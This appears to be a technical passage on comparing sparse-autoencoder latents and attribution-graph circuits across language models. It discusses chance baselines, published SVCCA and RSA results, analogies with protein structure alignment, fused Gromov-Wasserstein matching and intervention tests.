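The chance level for two dictionaries depends on the number of dimensions. A feature's best match among 4,096 random directions has a cosine of about 0.43 in 64 dimensions, 0.16 in 512, and 0.08 in 2,304, the width of Gemma-2-2B. A cosine of 0.4 is therefore no better than chance in 64 dimensions but far above it in 2,304.

Those figures assume that the overlay is already known. Fitting a rotation raises the chance level further, because the rotation adapts to whatever pairs it gets. If we pair n random directions with n others at random and apply the Kabsch algorithm, the singular values of M add up to about 0.85√(dn) when n is several times larger than d. The average cosine after the fit is therefore about

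0.85 √(d/n)

This is 0.30 for 4,096 latents in 512 dimensions, even though every pair is wrong, and 0.11 for 32,768 latents. A program that then looks for better partners and refits the rotation would raise the figure again.

The formula also shows how a similarity measure can rise with width alone, since the chance level grows with the square root of the dimension when the number of points is fixed. Gröger and colleagues' correction for this bias in CKA and similar measures is a searched null, because it picks the best-matching layers again after each shuffle.

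When matching uses activations, the correlation expected by chance depends on how often the latents are active. If two latents are each active on three of 30,000 tokens and share one of them, their correlation is about 0.33. Among 32,768 equally rare candidates, about ten would reach this correlation by chance. For latents active on a tenth of all tokens, the best chance correlation among the same number of candidates is only about 0.02. A single threshold would therefore be too strict for common latents or too lax for rare ones.

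One could build a suitable null by shifting one model's activations along the text by a random number of tokens and rerunning the whole search. The shift would preserve how active each latent is and which latents within a model are active together, but it would remove the link between the two models.

Blind matching from decoder directions needs a different null. Random directions are too easy to beat, for the reason Edgar and Sahakyan give for proteins. Real dictionaries have clusters and near-duplicates, which may make even two unrelated dictionaries resemble each other. An SAE trained on a network with random weights, or on a network trained on very different data, would be a harder test.

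### Testing geometry after pairing by activity

Lan and colleagues ran the most direct comparison so far of SAE geometry between language models. Most of it used public SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 latents. They paired latents by activity, as described earlier, using 10,000 to 30,000 tokens of web text. Then they filtered the pairs, removing:

- latents that responded most strongly to punctuation, spaces, line breaks or padding
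- pairs with no token in common among the five that activated each latent most
- pairs in which several latents had chosen the same partner
- pairs with a correlation below 0.1

This typically left about 20% of the latents. Lan and colleagues then compared the decoder directions of the remaining pairs using two measures.

Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) starts with one matrix per model, in which row i holds the decoder direction of that model's latent in pair i. It first reduces each matrix to its main directions of variation. It then finds a weighted sum of the first matrix's columns and a weighted sum of the second's that correlate as strongly as possible across the pairs, and repeats this for further sums. The score is the average of the top correlations. The weights can stretch a space as well as rotate it, so a high SVCCA score doesn't require the distances between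 latents to be equal in the two models.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distance matrix of each set of decoder directions and takes the rank correlation between the two matrices. Because it compares distances, it is the better guide to whether a method like Dali or Gromov-Wasserstein matching could work.

For a baseline, Lan and colleagues shuffled the pairs that had passed the filters and computed the scores again.

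| Models | Layers | Latents kept | SVCCA | Shuffled SVCCA | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version | 12 and 12 | About 50% | 0.84 | 0.008 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B | 11 and 21 | Typically 20% | 0.70 | 0.009 | 0.195 |
| Llama 3-8B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B | 25 and 25 | 7% | 0.30 | Not given | Not given |

They also compared Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m, and Gemma-1-2B with Gemma-2-2B. Middle layers agreed best. Layer pairs that included the first layer never beat the shuffled feature pairs, but almost all other layer pairs beat them at the 1% level, usually judged against 100 shuffles.

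A matching can easily score better than a shuffle across the whole dictionary, even if it pairs each emotion latent with one for the wrong emotion, because the broad layout would still agree. Lan and colleagues partly addressed this by selecting latents for one topic at a time and shuffling only within that topic. Between the two Pythia models, 24 emotion latents scored 0.83, against 0.15 when shuffled, and 228 time latents scored 0.59, against 0.05. Most topics also passed this test in the Gemma models, but countries did not (0.39 against 0.17, p = 0.07).

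The null doesn't repeat the search for pairs, but this matters less here than in protein alignment because the search maximised agreement in activity, while the score measures geometry. The filters are a bigger concern. Lan and colleagues found that removing punctuation latents raised the scores considerably, for example from an SVCCA of 0.73 to 0.94 between two SAEs on one small model. Removing latents for seven randomly chosen tokens left that score at 0.73, so the gain depends on which latents are removed. Even so, the results cover only a selected fifth of each dictionary.

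#### How much the SVCCA scores show

The reported SVCCA scores seem to rest on a single leading direction in each model, because the shuffled scores are close to what one direction would give by chance. The shuffled scores averaged 0.05, 0.12 and 0.15 for 228, 46 and 24 latents. Two unrelated lists of n numbers have an average correlation, ignoring sign, of about 0.8/√n, which gives 0.05, 0.12 and 0.16. A method that chose the best-correlated sums of even two directions per model would average about 0.24 for 24 shuffled latents.

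If so, an SVCCA of 0.7 means only that matched latents line up along one main axis, not that they share an overall arrangement. This would fit the low RSA scores. It might also explain why one pair of layers in the Pythia comparison scored 0.03 when latents could share partners and 0.35 when they couldn't, since a small change in the data can swap which direction comes first.

The RSA scores are clearly above chance but low for matching latents by distance. An RSA of 0.2 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.45 between partners, under the earlier rough rule that the correlation between distance tables is about the square of that cosine.

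#### The randomised model

SAEs trained on networks with random weights can yield latents that look interpretable, usually ones that respond to a single token. Agreement between models might therefore come from the text instead of anything the models learned. To check this, Lan and colleagues randomised the weights of Pythia-70m except for its embedding layer, trained SAEs on the randomised model, and compared them with SAEs trained on the original. SVCCA and RSA scores were very low, and only 1% of pairs passed the filters.

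Part of that drop comes from the SAEs, which Lan and colleagues trained on only 100 million tokens. Other comparisons using SAEs trained that briefly also kept only 2–4% of pairs. Two such SAEs, trained on the original model from different seeds, had an average SVCCA of 0.376 at matching layers, which is a fairer benchmark than the scores from the public SAEs.

The control also compares a random network with a trained one. Testing whether text alone makes dictionaries similar would require comparing two separately randomised networks, and the paper doesn't report that comparison.

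#### A follow-up on Gemma 2

Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Convergence*, repeated the method on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The highest SVCCA score was 0.73, between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger. The highest RSA score was 0.22. Shuffled pairs had SVCCA scores of 0.005 to 0.034. These results agree closely with those of Lan and colleagues for the same two models, so they are better evidence that the finding is repeatable than that it is general.

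Son and colleagues also merged topics. Latents for nature and people scored 0.63, but those for countries and people scored 0.03, below the shuffled average of 0.13. They suggest that the second combination is rare in the models' training data. It seems at least as likely that the leading directions swapped, since merging two sets of latents can easily change which direction dominates. The reported p-value of 0.02 is also puzzling, because a score below the shuffled average should have a high p-value.

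Like Lan and colleagues, Son and colleagues took their pairs from shared text and didn't try to find them from the geometry. One could use the same data to test whether the pairs can be found that way. This would mean hiding the pairs, running a blind matcher on the two sets of decoder directions, and comparing the number of pairs it recovers with the shuffled and searched nulls.

### What counts as the right answer

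Protein alignment programs often produce alignments that differ from those curated by experts. Mayr and colleagues tested six programs on 69 pairs of proteins with curated alignments. For a typical pair, Dali reproduced 91% of the curated alignment and the weakest program reproduced 60%. The averages were lower, at 76% and 51%, because some alignments failed badly. For four pairs, no program aligned any residue correctly.

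The programs also disagreed with one another. Mayr and colleagues found that the median agreement between two programs ranged from about 30% to 80% of aligned residues, depending on which two they compared. For 42% of the protein pairs, the six programs had no residue match in common. On a harder set, chosen for repeats, large insertions, circular permutations and flexible parts, most programs reproduced only about half of the reference matches.

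These figures are from 2007, and aligners have improved. *LoL-align*, a 2025 preprint, reports better alignments than TM-align and Dali at 5 to 20 times their speed.

Fold databases provide a coarser answer key, because they record whether two proteins belong together but not which residues match. They also aren't fully independent of the aligners. The curators of one such database, ECOD, compare sequences first, then use programs such as Dali to look for more distant relatives, and leave weak or disputed cases to human experts (Kawabata and Kinoshita, 2025, *Assessing Structural Classification Using AlphaFold2 Models Through ECOD‐Based Comparative Analysis*). Testing Dali against ECOD is therefore slightly circular.

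Neural networks offer better answer keys than proteins in some respects. Paired text that is withheld from the matcher and used only to score its result gives a reliable check on a rotation or on matched inputs. The check is less reliable for latents, because the answer key itself is derived from correlated activity, and a latent that has split into three has no single correct partner.

Researchers can also test a match by intervening on the models, which has no easy equivalent in comparing protein folds. They could remove a latent from one model and its supposed partner from the other, then check whether the next-word probabilities change in the same way on the same text. This matters because two latents can point in almost the same direction and have opposite effects, as Suvorikova and colleagues showed. Removing almost any strong latent might push a model towards common words, so the null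 for this test should include wrong partners that are equally strong and equally often active.

### Common descent or convergence

Two proteins may have similar folds because they descend from one ancestral protein (homology) or because they evolved those folds independently (analogy). Kawabata and Kinoshita note that chemistry and physics alone produce some regular shapes in unrelated proteins. A high TM-score or Z-score can't distinguish homology from analogy, so the databases keep separate levels for the two, and experts disagree about some cases.

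A network's history is usually easier to establish than a protein's. Two copies trained from different random seeds share an architecture and training data but no ancestor, so any features they share arose by convergence. *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021) compares this to dolphins and bats, which evolved echolocation separately. However, it notes that famous examples of convergence mostly concern abilities, whereas a shared feature is internal, more like two organisms evolving the same chemical.

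A fine-tuned model starts from the weights of its base model, so many of its features are probably inherited. Lan and colleagues' results fit this. About half the latents passed the filters between Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version, compared with about 22% between the middle layers of Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B.

Distillation lies between the two cases because the student model inherits no weights from its teacher but learns to imitate the teacher's outputs. Google trained Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B this way, so some of the agreement between them may come from their teachers.

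These terms can also describe architectures. *Measuring Neural Network Similarity* (2026) calls two architectures homologous if they share a blueprint, as the image networks ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 do. By that definition, two separately trained networks with the same architecture are also homologous, even though their features have no common origin. For features, it is more useful to ask whether the trained weights have a common source.

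A match that works is enough for reusing a probe, whether the features share an origin or developed independently. A claim that features are universal requires evidence that they developed independently. A match between a base model and its fine-tuned version is therefore weak evidence of universality, while a match between models from different developers, trained on different data, is stronger evidence.

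Common ancestry between two models helps when testing a blind matcher. A fine-tuned model usually keeps its base model's axes, so the cosines between decoder directions can show which features correspond without any shared text. The SAEs would need independent starting weights, because a shared random seed could create the agreement by itself. Lan and colleagues used Gemma Scope SAEs to compare Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version, and this problem rules out a simple reading of their comparison.

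## Matching circuits

A latent has causes and effects inside its model as well as a direction. Two latents may have nearly the same neighbours but opposite effects on the model's output, so knowing what each latent affects can distinguish candidates that geometry alone cannot. A circuit represents these causes and effects as a directed graph, where each node is a feature and the edge from s to t measures how strongly s affects t.

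Biologists also match graphs of this kind at a larger scale than a single fold. *Attributed Network Alignment* (2026) describes networks in which each node is a whole protein and each weighted edge is an interaction between two proteins. It also notes that connections alone are often not enough for matching. For example, matching records across two publication databases also requires the titles and authors' names.

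### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build such graphs for language models, one prompt at a time:

1. Train a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a feed-forward block's output from its input. In their version, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones.
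2. Run a prompt through the model with the transcoder's latents in place of the feed-forward blocks. Add error nodes for whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct, and hold the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their values for that prompt.
3. Compute the edges. Every remaining step between two latents is linear, so the effect of s on t is hₛ × w(s→t), where hₛ is the activation of s and w(s→t) adds up all the paths from the decoder vectors of s to the encoder vector of t.
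4. Remove the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output.

The edges into a latent add up to its total input, which makes them easy to interpret. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes while losing 20% of the behaviour explained, but the pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

The edges are effects inside a substitute for the model, so they may differ from the effects in the model itself. Without the error nodes, the best transcoder for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the model on only half of the test prompts. The graphs also show what information attention moves from one token to another, but not why the model attends to those tokens.

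If two models run on the same prompt and split it into the same tokens, the nodes for input tokens and output words in their graphs are already matched, so this is a comparison with paired inputs. Blind matching could use what Ameisen and colleagues call virtual weights. The virtual weight from feature s to feature t is the inner product of t's encoder vector with the sum of the decoder vectors through which s can reach t. Like a distance, it doesn't change when the whole residual stream rotates. Apart from differences in scale, two models' tables of virtual weights can therefore be compared without first overlaying their residual streams.

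Raw virtual weights include a lot of interference, meaning large weights between latents that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues reduce it by multiplying each weight by E[hₛhₜ]/E[hₜ], which is small if s is rarely active when t is. This correction needs activations from each model, but the models don't have to run on the same text, so a blind method could use it. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the corrected weights depend heavily on these co-activation statistics and represent inhibition poorly.

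### Adding edges to the objective

Fused Gromov-Wasserstein matching combines evidence about individual nodes with evidence about pairs. Vayer, Chapel and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Optimal Transport for structured data with application on graphs*. Let cᵢⱼ be the cost of matching latent i in one circuit with latent j in the other, eᵢₖ the effect of i on k in the first circuit, and fⱼₗ the effect of j on l in the second. With squared differences, the method chooses the match weights pᵢⱼ that minimise

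(1 − α) Σᵢⱼ cᵢⱼpᵢⱼ + α Σᵢⱼₖₗ (eᵢₖ − fⱼₗ)² pᵢⱼpₖₗ

Setting α to 0 gives ordinary optimal transport between nodes, and setting it to 1 gives plain Gromov-Wasserstein matching on the edges. The node cost can be computed from decoder angles after an overlay, from activity on shared text, or from the sorted lists of distances that Syrota and colleagues use. The sorted lists require neither an overlay nor shared text.

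An invented circuit for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" has four latents. Latent 1 represents Dallas, 2 represents Texas, 3 represents the United States, and 4 promotes the answer "Austin". Latents 2 and 3 are both 1.2 from latent 1 and 1.3 from latent 4. Latents 1 and 4 are 1.4 apart, and latents 2 and 3 are 1.1 apart. The second model's latents P, Q, R and S, taken in that order, have the same distances between them. Matching 2 with R and 3 with Q therefore fits the distances exactly as well as matching 2 with Q and 3 with R, and no method based on geometry could choose between the two.

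The edges are as follows, with all others zero:

| First model | Effect | Second model | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 0.8 | P → Q | 0.5 |
| 1 → 3 | 0.6 | P → R | 0.7 |
| 2 → 4 | 0.9 | Q → S | −0.2 |
| 3 → 4 | −0.3 | R → S | 0.8 |

Using the sorted distance lists for the node cost and giving each matched pair a weight of 1, three of the 24 possible pairings score as follows:

| Partners of 1, 2, 3, 4 | Node term | Edge term | Total with α = 0.5 |
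|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R, S | 0 | 2.52 | 1.26 |
| **P, R, Q, S** | **0** | **0.04** | **0.02** |
| S, R, Q, P | 0.04 | 3.32 | 1.68 |

The second row is the best of all 24 matchings. It matches Texas with R because both promote the answer, while the United States and Q both weakly suppress it. The last row matches the circuit backwards. Its edge term would be only 1.32 if the matcher ignored the edges' directions, so direction itself is useful evidence.

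Poor estimates of inhibition wouldn't matter much here. If both negative edges were recorded as zero, the edge term would be 0.03 for the correct pairing and 1.55 for the swapped one. Edges can't distinguish two latents with the same inputs and effects, but confusing them does little harm because they play the same role in the circuit.

Vayer and colleagues defined their method for undirected graphs. *Exploiting Edge Features in Graphs with Fused Network Gromov-Wasserstein Distance* (2023) extends it to directed edges with several properties, so each edge could carry both an effect and a decoder distance. One would also have to put the two models' effects on a common scale, for instance by dividing each effect on a latent by the total size of all effects on that latent, and then choose α. A bad choice of α could let a noisy edge table override good evidence about the nodes.

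The solver that Vayer and colleagues use can still stop at a poor answer, but circuits are much smaller than dictionaries, so running it from many starting points takes little compute. One step takes around 250 million operations for two graphs of 500 nodes.

#### Matching groups of latents

Grouping latents before matching makes the matching problem even smaller. Researchers studying attribution graphs often merge latents that have the same role on a prompt into a "supernode". In one of Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, three latents respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, and all three promote the same later latents. If a second model had only one latent for that word, matching the supernode to it would avoid the problem of splitting.

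Grouping by hand is slow, and Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that covered every grouping they needed. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model describe each latent and sort the descriptions into groups, called supernodes. They tested 100 questions that require an intermediate step, such as finding Texas before Austin, and the method produced a supernode for that step in 97 of them. On a separate set of 15 graphs, it usually produced seven or eight supernodes per graph. If two graphs have eight supernodes each, there are 40,320 ways to pair them one-to-one, so a program could check every one.

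The method ignores edges and layers when it forms groups, which Patel and colleagues list as a limitation. This is useful for matching, because agreement between the two models' edges is then independent evidence that the groups correspond. However, the groups can be too coarse, and on arithmetic prompts they missed known internal structure.

### Layers as a partial order

The latents in a circuit are partly ordered, unlike those in a dictionary, because a network's layers run in sequence. A latent in layer 3 can affect one in layer 9, but not the reverse.

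One could therefore align the layers first and match latents only within aligned layers. Let C(i, j) be the mismatch between the dictionaries at layer i of one model and layer j of the other, found by any of the methods above. The best alignment that keeps the layers in order comes from filling in a table:

D(i, j) = C(i, j) + min{ D(i−1, j−1), D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1) }

This is dynamic programming, as in protein alignment, except that a layer can match several consecutive layers instead of leaving a gap. That matters when one model is deeper than the other.

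*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for such an alignment. The researchers compared Pythia-160M, a 12-layer Transformer, with Mamba-130M, which has 24 layers and a different architecture. They trained an SAE with 24,576 latents at every layer and searched all of Mamba's layers for the best match to each Pythia latent. The best match for a latent in layer l of Pythia was usually near layer 2l of Mamba. If two Mamba layers correspond to each Pythia layer, restricting the search to those two would reduce the candidates for each latent from about 590,000 to about 49,000.

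Layer order constrains a match much less than sequence order does in a protein. It doesn't distinguish latents within a layer, and the residual stream blurs the boundaries between layers by carrying features forward. Two models might also carry out independent steps in opposite orders. An alignment that must preserve layer order would then miss one of the steps, just as a protein aligner that must preserve sequence order misses part of a circular permutation.

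### Latents across the layers of one model

Researchers have mostly matched latents between layers of a single model, to follow how features change with depth. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024; ICLR 2025) does this from weights alone. Its method, SAE Match, finds the one-to-one matching between two layers' SAE latents that minimizes the total squared difference between their encoder vectors, decoder vectors and offsets. This is a linear assignment problem because both layers read and write the same residual stream and so share its axes.

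Vectors in the residual stream grow longer with depth, but SAE decoder vectors all have about the same length. SAE Match corrects for this using the activation thresholds in the Gemma Scope SAEs. Each latent j is active only when its input exceeds a threshold θⱼ, and the method multiplies the latent's decoder vector by θⱼ and divides its encoder vector by θⱼ. This leaves the SAE's output unchanged but makes the decoder vectors reflect the scale of their layer, and matches made this way were better.

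Balagansky and colleagues asked a language model whether the written descriptions of matched latents in Gemma-2-2B meant the same thing. Almost none did in the early layers, but the number rose after the tenth. When matching started from layer 10, 12 or 20, similarity declined gradually and remained substantial for about five layers. They suggest that matching worked poorly in the early layers partly because the average number of latents active at once varied widely between the SAEs there, from about 59 to 141 in the first five layers.

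They also tested the matching without relying on descriptions. They assigned the latents' activations at one layer to their partners in the next, then used the next layer's decoder to predict the residual stream there. This skips a layer of the model. From the tenth layer onwards, skipping a layer this way only slightly reduced the model's accuracy in predicting text.

The Gemma Scope SAEs share a random seed, which casts doubt on some comparisons between models but seems less of a problem here. If the seed explained the matches, latent 17 in one layer should resemble latent 17 in the next, but pairing latents by number gave a large error.

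Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, represent each latent by the tokens on which it is most active, weighted by its activation, instead of by its decoder vector. To compare latents from two layers, they collect the residual stream or other activations of one of those layers for both sets of tokens, then use optimal transport to measure the distance between the two sets. Two latents can be close even if they share no tokens, as long as their tokens have similar activations in that layer.

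For each pair of layers, a language model judged whether 100 matched pairs had similar meanings:

| Layers compared | SAE Match | Cosine of decoder directions | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 55.6% | 66.2% | 68.2% |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 22.2% | 20.0% | 23.2% |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 10.0% | 12.4% | 17.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 and 13 | 17.2% | 20.4% | 58.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 and 25 | 6.6% | 10.0% | 33.6% |
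| Gemma-2-2B, 0 and 25 | 8.0% | 8.4% | 34.8% |

The large gains on Gemma probably exaggerate the method's advantage. The Gemma SAEs in this test were trained on the outputs of feed-forward blocks, while SAE Match was developed on the residual stream. The residual stream carries a feature from layer to layer in the same direction, but each feed-forward block outputs only what it adds to the stream, so neighbouring blocks are less likely to share directions. On GPT-2, where the SAEs used the residual stream, the differences were much smaller. The judge also used descriptions of the tokens that activate each latent, which are similar to the information the new method uses. When Cao and colleagues replaced Gemma's original latents with matched ones, the three methods affected the model's predictions almost equally.

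SAE Match depends on shared axes, which two separate models don't have, so it would need an overlay first. If the models differed only by the rotation symmetry of the residual stream, the same rotation would work for every layer, and one could fit it using all the layers together. Cao and colleagues' method wouldn't need a rotation, since one can look up the same token in either model, but it would need both models to be run on the same text. Neither paper tests its method between models.

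### Circuits compared between models

Wang and colleagues used different methods to match latents and circuits. For latents, they ran a million tokens through both models and matched each latent to the one in the other model whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. The average correlation was 0.68 between Pythia and Mamba, compared with 0.73 between two Pythia models trained from different seeds and 0.81 between two sets of SAEs on the same Pythia model. Random SAEs with the same sparsity averaged below 0.2. By this measure, changing the architecture made little more difference than changing the seed. However, the highest correlations mostly came from simple latents that respond to single tokens.

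The work on circuits examined induction, in which a model continues a repeated pattern. If a text contains A followed by B, the model predicts B when A appears again. In a Transformer, induction relies mainly on two attention heads. One copies information about A to the position of B, and the other uses that information to find B when A returns.

Mamba has no attention heads and instead carries a running state along the text. To locate its circuit, Wang and colleagues used path patching, which replaces the signal along one path with the signal from an altered text and measures how much the prediction changes. The state at layer 17 affected the prediction most. A local operation in that layer combines A and B and writes the result into the state one token after B. The model retrieves this result when A appears again.

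Wang and colleagues conclude that both models use the same algorithm, apart from this delay of one token. They matched the two circuits' steps by hand and note that they didn't measure the circuits' similarity. A graph matcher would have to handle the delay, because Mamba's circuit has a node at the token after B and the Transformer's doesn't. It would also need a source of edges other than an attribution graph, because the Transformer's induction circuit depends on where a head attends, which attribution graphs leave out.

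*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a test of whether two models use the same algorithm that doesn't require matching their parts. The test, called Congruity, makes variants of each model by disturbing components outside the circuit for a task, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. It then takes two variants of one model and one of the other, and checks whether the same-model pair or a cross-model pair has more similar representations, measured by how well a linear map converts one to the other. If the models use the same algorithm, the same-model pair should be closer only about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If the same-model pair is always closer, the score is 0.

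Sun and Toneva first applied the test to small Transformers that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms for this task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. The score was high when two sets of variants shared an algorithm, averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting. The test can therefore detect partial similarity as well as a complete match.

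They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier studies had found one circuit in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one across the Pythia models. The scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two.

This second result is harder to interpret. Models in one family also share training data and many design choices, which could make their representations similar whatever algorithm they use. Two families aren't enough to separate these explanations. The test also relied on interpretation already done in those earlier studies to identify which components lay outside the circuit.

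| Comparison | Where the correspondence came from |
|---|---|
| SAE Match, layers of one model | Search, using weights only |
| Cao and colleagues, layers of one model | Paired inputs, then transport between sets of examples |
| Wang and colleagues, latents in Pythia and Mamba | Paired inputs |
| Wang and colleagues, induction circuits | By hand |
| Sun and Toneva, whole models | None between parts; the models' representations were compared on paired inputs |

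None of these studies used the edges of two circuits to search for matching latents, so it is unknown how well fused matching would work between language models.

### Same function, different wiring

Even a perfect matcher would fail if two models solved the same task in different ways. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports mixed evidence on whether models share circuits. Several kinds of attention head, including induction heads, appear in many language models. But one study found that two models trained from different starting weights developed qualitatively different circuits for modular addition, which is arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. GPT-2 and Pythia also have different circuits for choosing between the names John and Mary.

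Similar wiring can also serve different functions. The review describes two tasks, the one about John and Mary and another about the colours of objects, whose circuits share some components. A matcher that compared only those components would find a close match between circuits for different tasks. Small graphs are especially prone to such matches. Many circuits probably contain a latent that detects something, one that represents a related concept and one that promotes an answer, so a chain of three nodes would find a match in almost any circuit.

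Sun and Toneva cite a proof that the relation between algorithms and circuits is many-to-many, so they compare sets of variants instead of single circuits. For the same reason, we can't infer from a poor fused matching score that two models use different algorithms, or from a good score on one prompt that they use the same one. Matching graphs from many prompts would help, because wiring that agrees by accident on one prompt is unlikely to agree on all of them.

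Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* that researchers rarely test whether a circuit reappears when they retrain the same architecture. Without that baseline, it is hard to say how much disagreement between different models is meaningful.

### Testing a match by intervention

Removing a latent and its supposed partner, as described earlier, is a more precise test in a circuit because we can predict the size and sign of each effect from the edges. In the Dallas example, setting latent 2 to zero removes an effect of 0.9 on latent 4. If R is latent 2's true partner, setting R to zero should also weaken the answer, with a predicted drop of 0.8. Setting the wrong partner, Q, to zero should strengthen the answer slightly.

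The test has to use evidence that the matcher hasn't already used. If the edges helped to choose the match, agreement between them proves little. The test could use new prompts, or let attention patterns respond to the intervention. Ameisen and colleagues kept attention fixed when building and testing their graphs, and found the test results broadly consistent with the graphs. Letting attention vary would test a part of the computation that the graphs leave out.

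Intervening on supernodes is better than intervening on single latents. If one model has a single Texas latent and the other has three, removing one of the three may do little even if the match is correct. Patel and colleagues found that suppressing their intermediate-step supernodes in Gemma-2-2B made the correct answer less likely, and doubling the supernodes' activations made it more likely. Finding the same pattern in a second model would support a match only weakly, because many latents might raise or lower an answer's probability.

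Specific errors are more informative. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59 and suppressed the latents for a final digit of 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the ones place. If suppressing the matched latents in another model also produced 98, general damage would be an unlikely explanation. But the errors aren't fully predictable even within one model. Suppressing the latents for a final digit of 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6 in the ones place.

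Replacing one intermediate value with another could show that two models share a step even when the connections around it differ. On the Dallas prompt, one could switch off the Texas latents in both models and switch on the California latents. If both models then answered "Sacramento", each would be using the state to find the capital.
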